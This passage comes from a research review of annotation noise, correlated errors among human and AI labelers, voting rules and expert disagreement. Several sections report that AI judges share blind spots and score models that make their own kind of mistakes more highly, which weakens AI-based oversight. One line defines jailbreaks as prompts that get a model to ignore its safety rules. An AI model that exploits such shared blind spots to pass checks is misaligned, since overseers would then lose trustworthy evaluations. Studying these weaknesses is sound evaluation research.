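People disagreed with themselves nearly as often as they disagreed with each other. A few careless workers don't explain this, since individual repeat agreement ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%. The offensive-language task has two labels, so the steps above apply to it. They give a slip rate of about 15% and an estimate that two people's usual answers differ on 12.5% of items, compared with raw disagreement of 32%. This suggests that much of the apparent difference of opinion is inconsistency within each person. But earlier labelers had disagreed strongly on all of these items, so the figures are probably worse than for a typical dataset, and many items may have had no usual answer.

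The experiment also tested whether the two kinds of agreement reveal why people disagree. Abercrombie and colleagues expected subjective items to produce steady labels that differ between people, and ambiguous or difficult items to produce labels that also change over time. Two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their classifications did not significantly predict either kind of agreement. The researchers also struggled to agree with each other, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task. The experiment was small, but it does not support inferring the cause of a disagreement from the two agreement scores alone.

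Pathologists repeat their own labels more consistently on clear cases. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a course that taught 751 pathologists to score a protein on tumor cells. In 4,441 cases, a pathologist scored the same sample on two days, and the two scores fell on the same side of the cutoff 95.9% of the time with a 1% cutoff and 91.4% with a 50% cutoff. Pathologists were much less consistent on borderline diagnoses in earlier research cited by *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, in which they re-read breast biopsies they had diagnosed at least several months before. They repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of cancers confined to the milk ducts, but for only 53% of benign samples with abnormal cells.

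High repeat agreement doesn't show that a labeler is right, especially when the labeler is an AI model. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), the language model Llama rated 1,000 texts for empathy twice, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.99 between the two sets of ratings, compared with 0.80 between two different models. A labeler this consistent makes almost no random errors, so nearly all of its errors must be stable, and asking it again won't reveal them. The models also agreed with each other more than with crowd workers. The paper presents this as possible evidence that the crowd's labels are noisy, but it could equally mean that the models share errors.

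Not every change of mind is random, either. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and name the function of each, then do it again months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but named the segments differently. The two readings followed similar sequences of functions, offset by one step. One reader is a very small sample, but the formula above would count a shift like this as a series of slips rather than a single change of interpretation.

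### When the truth differs between people

For tasks where several answers are defensible, Chew and colleagues replace the single right answer with a personal truth for each labeler, μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ. Here δᵢⱼ is the stable difference between how labeler *i* understands item *j* and how people in general understand it. A label is then an error if it doesn't meet the labeler's own standard. For example, someone who considers sarcasm offensive but keeps missing it in remarks like "Whatever you say, boss" is making a stable error by their own standard.

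Labels alone can't separate δᵢⱼ from a stable error, since both make a person give the same unusual answer every time. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) therefore asked people for their reasons. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, 1,933 in total. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation for it. If two different labels pass this check, the disagreement counts as legitimate.

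In one example, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" each. The second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither" because the text gives no maximum price, and both stood by this later. A third chose "follows" and a fourth chose "contradicts". These last two rejected their own explanations in the second round, so their labels count as errors. But two of the other annotators accepted the explanation for "contradicts", so that label would have been kept if the decision had been left to a vote of the other annotators.

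When they reviewed their work, annotators stood by 88.6% of their own explanations, and a majority of the other three annotators accepted 82.8%. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.35 for the original labels, 0.50 after removing labels that the annotators who gave them had rejected, and 0.69 after removing labels that peers had rejected. Some of that rise is automatic, since discarding unpopular labels leaves less to disagree about. But an average of 1.5 labels per item survived self-review, so much of the disagreement did not come from mistakes that annotators recognized on a second look.

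Self-review works well for slips, but it is a weak test for capability limits, because a person who misunderstands a text will probably find the same bad explanation convincing a month later. This may have happened in VariErr. Of the 153 explanations for "neither" that failed review, 92 were rejected only by peers and still accepted by the annotators who wrote them. These might be stable errors that the writers couldn't see, or legitimate readings that the others didn't share. If all four annotators share a misunderstanding, the explanation passes both self-review and peer review.

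The method also takes a lot of work. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng propose having AI models generate and check the explanations instead, partly because four people may miss some plausible labels. Reasons seem to carry information that labels lack. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that two annotators' explanations are more alike when they use the same type of reasoning than when they merely choose the same label.

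### Testing the model on VariErr

Chew and colleagues used VariErr to estimate the effects in their formula. They first assumed that each item had one true label, the one whose explanations received the most approvals, and counted any other label as an error. On the scale of the S-shaped curve, the errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74) than between labelers (0.30). Sentence length and word overlap explained almost nothing. The odds of an error were nine times higher on ambiguous items, but this is close to true by definition. An item counted as ambiguous if annotators had approved more than one label, and on such items someone has usually given a label other than the one assumed to be true.

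They also interpreted a standard deviation of 0.22 between "trials" as evidence of occasion effects, which is doubtful because nobody in VariErr labeled an item twice. The two trials apply different definitions of error to the same label, one of which takes the explanation into account, so the difference between them depends on the definitions and not on anyone's fatigue or attention.

The result reversed with personal truths, where a label is an error if the labeler who gave it later rejected it. Items hardly differed (0.05), but labelers differed a great deal (1.19). This implies that a typical labeler would reject about 7% of their own explanations, while one who was a standard deviation stricter would reject about 21%. Labelers were also less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items, which suggests that they saw those choices as reasonable even if others disagreed.

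A third analysis, of all 7,710 usable judgments, suggests that the annotators differed mainly in how harshly they judged, rather than in how many errors they made. The variance between judges was 1.16, but the variance between the people who wrote the explanations was only 0.02. The variance was 0.94 between items and 0.23 between particular pairs of writer and judge, meaning that some pairs found each other's reasoning a little more convincing than others did.

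Chew and colleagues conclude that personal truths describe VariErr better than a single shared truth, but their results only partly meet their own criteria. They had said that under personal truths, the variance between writers and between pairs should be much larger than the variance between items. Both are much smaller, and only the differences between judges fit their conclusion. With four annotators, any estimate of how much people differ is also rough. It seems safer to describe the data as a mixture of hard items and strict or lenient judges.

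They also warn that pairs of people might agree because they share a rule of thumb or the same training, and that groups might disagree because one knows more than the other. So a pattern that looks like legitimate disagreement can come from limits on what labelers can judge, and this warning matters more on hard tasks.

### Separating groups without repeated labels

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about who the labelers are instead of asking them twice. Its statistical model extends Dawid and Skene's approach by giving each item one true label per group, such as an age or education group. The model estimates each labeler's probability of departing from their group's true label. The researchers call any such departure spam, whether it comes from a random click or an honest mistake. If most younger labelers call a remark polite and most older ones call it rude, the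 model keeps both answers. It gives less weight to the labels of an older labeler who disagrees with the rest of that group on many items.

In simulations, 80% of the 150 labelers belonged to a majority group and 20% to a minority, and each of 500 items received five labels. As the groups disagreed on more items, standard methods increasingly got the minority's view wrong, while NUTMEG still recovered most of it. Its estimates of each labeler's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that assumes a single true label. Small groups need many more labels. Five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a group making up 30% of labelers, but even fifteen did not reach that accuracy for a group of 10%. The simulations were an easier test than real data because the labelers behaved exactly as the model assumes. In tests on real data, models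 trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than models trained on labels from the other methods, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness.

NUTMEG treats any consistent difference between groups as legitimate. If nurses and passers-by consistently gave different answers to a question about vitamin D, it would record each group's answer as true for that group, although only one group is right. A developer has to decide beforehand whether groups can reasonably differ on the task.

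Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a shortcut for AI labelers in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*. They give a second pair of people the same task and compare the pair's error rate *h* with the model's error rate *m*. They then attribute a fraction *h*/(*h* + *m*) of the model's errors to ambiguity in the task, and the rest to the model. If both rates are 10%, half of the model's errors count as ambiguity. The formula gives the same answer whether the people and the model fail on the same items or on completely different ones, so it is at best a rough guide. It also can't distinguish an ambiguous item from a clear one that is too hard for both.

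### Why there is so little evidence from hard tasks

Most of these studies use short texts that anyone can read, and many ask for judgments of tone or offense. One reason is the time that repeated labeling takes. VariErr's first round took about three minutes per item, but if a technical answer takes an expert two hours to check, four experts would need 8,000 hours to check 500 answers twice. Keeping people for a second round is hard even on short tasks. Of the 30 crowd workers who began Abercrombie and colleagues' first task, only 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks.

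Memory is another obstacle. People forget how they rated a sentence, but a mathematician who spent an afternoon finding a gap in a proof will probably recognize the proof a month later. Waiting longer gives the mathematician time to learn something relevant, so a changed answer may reflect new knowledge rather than a slip.

Many researchers who collect repeated or explained labels want to show that disagreement can be legitimate, so they choose tasks and items on which people disagree for good reasons. The main exceptions here are studies of fingerprints and biopsies, but these involve perceptual judgments in which the expert sees all the evidence at once. A labeler checking a long argument or a large program can miss a step entirely, so the repeat-agreement figures may not apply to those tasks.

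A developer can find out whether slips could account for a 30% error rate on their own task without running the full design. Having labelers repeat 100 items takes 200 hours of expert time at two hours per item. If they agree with themselves on 90, the 95% confidence interval for repeat agreement is about 84% to 96%, which corresponds to a slip rate between 2% and 9% if slips are spread evenly.

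## Does adding more labelers, human or AI, remove the errors?

Extra votes help most when labelers make errors on different items. Researchers with gold labels can measure how often the errors coincide and use that to estimate how much new information another vote adds.

### The effective number of votes

Write 1 for each item a labeler gets wrong and 0 for each item they get right, and let *r* be the average correlation between two labelers' lists. If *r* is 0, their errors coincide only as often as chance predicts. If *r* is 1, everyone makes the same errors. Averaging the lists of *n* independent labelers divides the variance by *n*, but if the lists are correlated, averaging divides it by only

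*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This is the effective number of votes. If nine judges are worth two votes, then 9 / (1 + 8*r*) = 2, so *r* is about 0.44. The table compares this panel with one whose errors are only weakly correlated.

| Judges | Effective votes, *r* = 0.1 | Effective votes, *r* = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.3 |

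As the panel grows, the result of the formula approaches 1/*r*. When *r* is 0.44, that limit is about 2.3 independent judges, so a panel of a thousand would be barely more informative than a panel of nine.

The effective number of votes shows how much new information a panel adds, but it doesn't determine how accurate the majority will be. Consider two pools in which labelers judge each item independently:

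| | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Per-item accuracy | 0.95 on half the items, 0.55 on the rest | 0.85 on 80% of items, 0.35 on the rest |
| Average accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Correlation *r* | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Most effective votes possible | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Accuracy of a very large panel | 100% | 80% |

Errors cluster on the harder items in both pools. Labelers in Pool 1 are still slightly better than chance on those items, so a large enough vote gets them right. Labelers in Pool 2 are no better than chance on some of them, so adding votes doesn't fix those errors. A high *r* is therefore a reason to doubt that more votes will help, but it doesn't prove that they won't.

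### Nine judges worth two votes

The nine-judge figure comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine AI models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In two of the tests, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In a third they chose the better of two hypotheses, and in a fourth the better of two AI answers. Each test had 1,000 items. Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority vote would have been if the judges had erred independently, allowing for each judge's error rates and for how much people disagreed about each item.

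| Test | *r* | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Two hypotheses (AlphaNLI) | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Two AI answers (RewardBench) | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel of nine judges never clearly beat its best member, although a developer would need gold labels to identify that member. On MNLI, all nine gave the same label to 319 items and were wrong on 9% of them. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong label.

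Changing the prompt made little difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised *r* to 0.46. Choosing models from different developers didn't help much either, since their average correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.44 for models from the same developer. The most similar pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model. Other ways of counting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, apart from one method that helped on some tests and hurt on others. On MNLI, the Dawid–Skene method did worse than a simple majority.

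In the first three tests, an answer counts as an error if it differs from the majority of 100 human annotators. Kohli drew the items from a collection built to study human disagreement, so models that share a stricter reading of "contradicts" would count as making the same mistake. This problem doesn't explain the result on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers. Kohli also estimates that ten people would be worth four to six votes on the language tests. That comparison favors people because the human votes are simulated draws from the same annotators who defined the correct answers, so a mistake shared by most of them could not count as an error.

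A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labeling data for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. Their average correlation was 0.36, which made them worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

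Judges can also share blind spots in mathematics, where the correct answers are known. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), eight AI judges assessed answers to competition problems. Of the 11,015 wrong answers, a third were each accepted by at least six judges. If each judge had independently accepted half of the wrong answers, that share would have been only about 14%. Many of the answers were attempts at the same problems, so these aren't thousands of separate blind spots. But where most judges accepted a wrong answer, adding similar judges would make that false positive more certain.

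### Do more capable models make more similar mistakes?

Better judges make fewer errors, but the errors that remain may overlap more. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

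Models from the same developer shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even after accounting for developer. On the first leaderboard, the researchers' regression implies that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average share a wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy. On the second, the difference is about 5 points.

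*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. The measure compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree, and rescales the difference as Cohen's kappa does. It counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every option. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on two sets of difficult questions, then compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not the main explanation.

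This similarity distorts the scores that models give each other. When Goel and colleagues asked a large Qwen model to mark answers without an answer key, it scored a smaller Qwen model at 71% and a Llama model at 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was 51% accurate and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. According to Kim and colleagues, this can happen because a judge that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer as correct when another model gives it.

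Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question whether models are unusually alike. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, they reanalyzed the leaderboard data from Kim and colleagues with a statistical model from educational testing that gives each question its own difficulty. Most of the excess similarity disappeared, and some pairs of models became slightly less alike than expected. Models may look alike simply because they all pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones.

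But Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same gap in its knowledge, questions in that gap look difficult, and the analysis attributes the errors to the questions. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models did not seem alike at all, but similarity emerged as they added models from other developers. They conclude that they can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

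If most available models get an item wrong, their majority vote is wrong too, whether the cause is a difficult item or similar models. The cause therefore hardly matters to a developer deciding whether to add a tenth judge. It matters more for deciding what to try next, because a person or a differently trained model might not have a weakness that existing models share.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the trend as well. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.65 between 15 small models' errors on rough numerical estimates, using measures that limit the effect of extreme values. It lists errors in the key among the possible causes, along with similar training text and how the questions were written. If a key is wrong on 2% of questions and good models get those questions right, the faulty questions make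 up a tenth of the apparent errors of a model that scores 80%, but half of those of a model that scores 96%. The apparent errors of accurate models would then overlap more, because those models would all be marked wrong on the same faulty questions.

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones, but the trend is still a reason to measure *r* again whenever you upgrade a panel. In Kohli's study, keeping only the best judge from each developer left seven judges worth 1.9 votes, which implies that *r* rose from 0.39 to about 0.44.

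### When a mixed panel does help

Comparing answers from different models works well on some reasoning problems. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one model produced twelve candidate answers to each problem, and the method chose among them based on how far other models agreed. On the benchmark with the largest gain, this picked a correct answer for 56.7% of problems, compared with 36.7% for taking the first model's most common answer and 30.0% for asking a single model to check the candidates. The paper attributes the gain to errors that differ between models. The form of the answers probably helps too. A numerical problem has countless wrong answers, so models that fail in different ways are unlikely to land on the same one, whereas judges who can only accept or reject an answer all give the same verdict when they are wrong.

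Polling has done worse on factual questions whose answers can't easily be checked. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested five models on five benchmarks and found that polling didn't consistently improve accuracy, even with 25 times the computation of a single answer.

The choice of models can matter more than their number. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) grouped 25 models by how they reasoned on separate tasks and took one representative from each of three groups. On both benchmarks, these three predicted future events better than a vote of all 25, using about 12% as many queries. Three models chosen without such a procedure may add very little over one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent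 votes.

The same paper cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable, because the human figures come from different questions and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Even if they were, a correlation of 0.3 would limit a human panel of any size to 3.3 effective votes.

### What a vote of specialists missed

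*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) directly compares a vote of medical experts with a consensus reached through discussion. Three retina specialists, each working alone, graded photographs for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The five grades were none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative, the most advanced stage. The specialists then discussed every image on which they had disagreed until they reached a consensus, a procedure called adjudication. Three general ophthalmologists, who took no part in the discussion, also graded the images.

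The consensus identified moderate or worse disease in 210 of 1,813 images. The table shows how many of these each grader or group had called mild or healthy.

| Grader | Missed cases of moderate or worse disease |
|---|---|
| One retina specialist | 18% to 26% |
| Majority of three specialists | 25 of 210 (12%) |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 34 of 210 (16%) |
| Majority of all six | 32 of 210 (15%) |

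Voting helped, but the specialists still missed 25 cases, calling 22 of those eyes healthy. They also called 58 of the 125 mild cases healthy. Adding three less specialized doctors increased the number of missed cases to 32. Part of that increase may depend on how the researchers broke ties, which can occur in an even-sized panel.

The vote could have missed this many cases even if the specialists shared no blind spot. If each specialist had missed cases independently at their individual rate, at least two of the three would have missed the same case about 13% of the time, close to the 12% observed. But the study's design hides the most worrying errors, those that all three made. The specialists discussed only images on which they had disagreed, so if all three overlooked the same lesion, the image stayed in the record as healthy. The vote therefore probably missed more than 12% of cases.

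To find the causes of such errors, one specialist reviewed 193 cases in which the ophthalmologists' majority decision differed from the consensus. In 36%, the majority had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease. Another 20% involved artifacts, such as dust on the lens that looks like a lesion, and in 16% the disagreement was over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a small hemorrhage. A missed microaneurysm may be a random error, but Krause and colleagues note that the same artifacts appeared in many images and caused the same disagreements each time, which makes them a source of systematic error.

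During discussion, the specialists also found that the official definitions didn't settle some cases, such as whether an eye with numerous hemorrhages was moderate or severe, and they agreed on more precise definitions. Some of the apparent errors in the vote were therefore differences in where people set the boundary between severity levels.

Adjudication can be repeated with similar results. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, four panels working through an online tool closely matched grades from the original procedure, with weighted kappas of 0.92 to 0.96, so the outcome doesn't depend heavily on one persuasive panelist. Adjudicated grades can still be wrong if the images lack the necessary information. Krause and colleagues acknowledge that properly diagnosing swelling at the center of the retina generally requires three-dimensional images or a different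 kind of scan, neither of which their graders had.

The better labels let the researchers see an improvement in their AI model that errors in the specialists' majority vote had mostly hidden. They tested whether sharper images helped the model detect mild or worse disease, using a score on which 1 means perfect separation of diseased and healthy eyes. Sharper images improved the score by less than 1% when measured against the majority vote, but raised it from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the adjudicated grades.

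### Asking people what others will answer

Voting gives each person's answer the same weight, whether it comes from a common mistake or from knowledge few people have. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a rule that can favor the rare knowledge without gold labels. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The rule then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

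The paper's example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say yes and predict, on average, that 85% will say yes. The other 40 know the capital is Harrisburg but also know that many people don't, so they predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 70 = 79% for yes and 21% for no. Since 40% actually say no, that answer is more common than predicted, and the rule correctly selects it.

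The rule works here because the people who know the answer can also foresee the mistake, while those who make the mistake don't realize there is another answer. Weighting votes by confidence wouldn't have fixed the problem, because both groups in the real experiment were about equally confident.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall, 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. The rule can also help when experts share a bias, as they did on the art questions. Professionals know that most artworks are cheap, so they tend to guess low. A typical professional had a 30% chance of recognizing that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, and the majority did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share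 of votes needed for a "high" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

The "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer that more people give than respondents predicted, is unreliable when nobody in the pool knows the right answer. Suppose no one has heard of Harrisburg, 95 out of 100 people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they predict on average that 93% will say so. The rule then picks Philadelphia, which is wrong. If they had predicted 97%, the rule would have rejected Philadelphia, but only by luck, because the five dissenters were guessing. Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule finds the best answer given the evidence that respondents have, assuming they reason correctly from it, but it can't supply evidence that none of them has.

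A mistaken minority can also mislead the "surprisingly popular" rule. If 10% of people believe a rumor and the average prediction is that 5% will, the rumor is surprisingly popular, so the rule selects it. On a hard technical task, the rule is therefore most promising when a few labelers can see a subtle flaw and know that others will miss it. If the same proof fools all the labelers, they have no reason to expect disagreement.

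*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) argues that the human version of the rule can fail when it combines answers from AI models, and proposes an "inverse" version that uses the correlations between models' answers across many questions. Those correlations are calculated without gold labels, so they can't reveal a mistake that every model makes.

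## When experts disagree on hard questions, is it noise?

Careful reading should settle a disagreement between experts if one of them misread the question. It should help much less if they expect different methods to work or want different things from the answer. Researchers have measured how often experts disagree about research proposals, professional work and exam questions, and sometimes recorded the reasons. The results give a rough idea of how much of the disagreement is labeler noise.

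### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. There is no answer key for this task, so the paper compares the models' choices with human judgments. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote three proposals for each of 45 prompts describing a research problem, 135 in all. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field judged the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each prompt.

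Each researcher first worked alone, scoring every proposal overall from 1 to 5 and rating their confidence on each prompt as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs. Partners discussed their disagreements for about 12 minutes per prompt, and each revised their own scores and confidence. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two people in the other pair, who had taken no part in that discussion. They left out ties, so random guessing would give 50% agreement.

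Before discussion, agreement was 53%. If every comparison had a right answer, the limit derived earlier from agreement rates would put the researchers' average accuracy at 62% or less. After discussion, agreement was 68% among judgments that researchers made with strong confidence. That rise combines the effect of talking with the effect of dropping the less confident judgments, and the full results separate the two:

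| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which went from 53% to 49% across all judgments. Without discussion, agreement among only the confident judgments was 59%. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when the researchers had discussed their judgments and were confident afterward.

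Discussion may have improved the judgments of people who ended up confident, but it may also have changed who was confident. A researcher who hears a good objection might keep the same score but lower their confidence, which would leave the easier comparisons in the "strong" row. The drops in the other two rows fit that explanation, although they could be due to chance.

Baig and colleagues also averaged each confident researcher's pre-discussion scores with their partner's. Agreement was 57%, no better than the 59% for the confident researchers alone, so they conclude that talking added information that the separate scores lacked. But they started from the judgments that were confident before discussion, so the test can't distinguish better scores from better-placed confidence. The result is slight evidence against noise as the main cause of disagreement. If partners differed mostly because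 of independent slips, averaging should have helped, as it did when Carragher and Hancock averaged people's responses to pairs of faces. But with only 44 comparisons, a small benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

The 68% is also imprecise because it comes from only 58 comparisons. Even if these are all independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 80%. All seven researchers who gave confident judgments after discussion agreed with the other pair more often on those judgments than on their solo ones. But four of the seven contributed four comparisons or fewer, and the one who contributed more than half of the comparisons had agreement rise only from 59% to 62%.

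### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, to summarize 129 disagreements and sort them by main cause. The right-hand column below is this report's own interpretation.

| Main cause | Share | What would probably settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer proposal |
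| It was unclear how well the proposal answered the prompt | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% | A literature search |
| They had different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize | 23% | Doing the research |
| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% | Agreeing on the weights |
| Other | 19% | Unknown |

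Misreading is the clearest case of labeler noise. Together, misreading, confusing text and unclear instructions account for 28% of disagreements, and better reading or writing might remove these. Another 44% arise because labelers have different expectations or weigh considerations differently, and careful reading would leave most of those disagreements in place.

In one discussion, a researcher preferred a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) leave detectable traces, because she saw it as a simple first step that later work could build on. Her partner thought it was too obvious and preferred a more novel one. They understood each other's reasons but kept their rankings. This is legitimate disagreement, and a third opinion would only show which preference is more common.

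Different expectations are harder to classify. Whether a technique will generalize is a factual question, so if two people expect opposite results, at least one is wrong. But rereading the proposal won't settle it, and a more experienced colleague might not know either. The dispute comes from a capability limit that everyone involved may share, even though it looks like a difference of opinion.

These percentages are rough because the same model wrote the summaries, devised the categories and did the sorting. They also cover only disagreements that came up in conversation, so, as with the retina specialists, they leave out mistakes that both partners made. The researchers worked quickly, averaging about six minutes to score each proposal alone and four minutes to discuss it. Slower reading would probably have prevented some misreadings, so substantive disputes would have made up a larger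 share of the remaining disagreements.

Agreement over all judgments didn't rise after discussion, although it could have risen by as much as eight points if misreading caused 17% of disagreements and discussion corrected all of it. Perhaps the partners in each pair came to agree with each other but moved further from the other pair's view.

### The comparisons that TASTE leaves out

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence after discussion and scored at least two points apart. They used each proposal in at most ten pairs. For proposals that answered different prompts, raising the minimum score gap from one point to two increased agreement from 64% to 79%.

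This left 92 pairs, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on 77% of them. The estimate is indirect because 74 of the pairs compare proposals written for different prompts, and often nobody outside the original discussion had scored both, so they drew a score for each proposal from researchers in the opposing pair and checked which was higher. Seven pairs produced ties, so the figure covers 85. A more common method, which counts only researchers who scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. The 77% estimate also depends on which pairs they removed to enforce the limit of ten, and it ranged from 70% to 82% when they made most of those removals at random.

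Each of Baig and colleagues' 92 "gold labels" is a single researcher's preference, with no independent evidence that it is correct. Three researchers supplied 79 of the labels, and one of them supplied 38.

The filters use only the scores and confidence of the person who gave the label, so Baig and colleagues did not pick pairs because other people agreed. But they checked the effect of the filters on the same judgments they used for the final estimate, which may make it slightly too high. The filters also remove most of the hard comparisons. Of the 135 possible pairs of proposals for the same prompt, with three proposals per prompt, only 18 are in the final test. For most of the others, no researcher both saw a large difference and was confident. A research manager choosing between projects has to make those comparisons too, so the 77% agreement rate applies to fairly clear cases and is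 too high for research judgment in general.

### A narrower question about research

Experts agree more when the question is narrower and the unclear cases are gone. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis, regardless of whether the idea was new or important. They took papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and used an AI model to extract each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan without the results. ICLR's reviewers had already scored the papers for soundness. Ho and colleagues kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar scores, and dropped those with middling scores. They labeled the remaining 1,099 proposals sound or unsound by their average score.

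Twelve machine-learning researchers then relabeled 327 of the proposals, one researcher to each, without seeing the results or the reviewers' scores. The accuracy figures that Ho and colleagues report imply these counts:

| | New expert: sound | New expert: unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers: sound | 69 | 50 | 119 |
| Reviewers: unsound | 17 | 191 | 208 |
| Total | 86 | 241 | 327 |

The labels match on 260 proposals (80%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53. The 80% agreement is much higher than the 53% in TASTE before discussion, but these proposals had already passed a filter for agreement among the original reviewers.

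Where the new experts still disagreed with the reviewers, they were mostly stricter. They rejected 42% of the proposals the reviewers had found sound and accepted only 8% of those the reviewers had found unsound. Random slips would probably have produced a more even split. More likely, the two groups saw different evidence. The reviewers read finished papers, and a convincing result can make people less worried about a doubtful design. The extraction may also have left out details that made some plans sound. But only one new expert judged each proposal, so a few strict individuals could account for part of the difference, and the data don't show how often the new experts would have agreed with each other.

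Disagreement between the labels doesn't explain the poor performance of the AI models that Ho and colleagues tested. With an ordinary prompt, twelve models accepted an average of 65% of the proposals that the reviewers had found unsound, and the same share of those that the new experts had found unsound. If bad labels were creating many of these false positives, the rate should have dropped sharply on proposals that both groups called unsound, but it was still 63%. A stricter prompt cut false positives to 15% by the new experts' labels, but the models then recognized only about a third of the sound proposals. So even when experts disagree a fair amount, their labels can still reveal a large, consistent error in a model.

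### Grading a day's work

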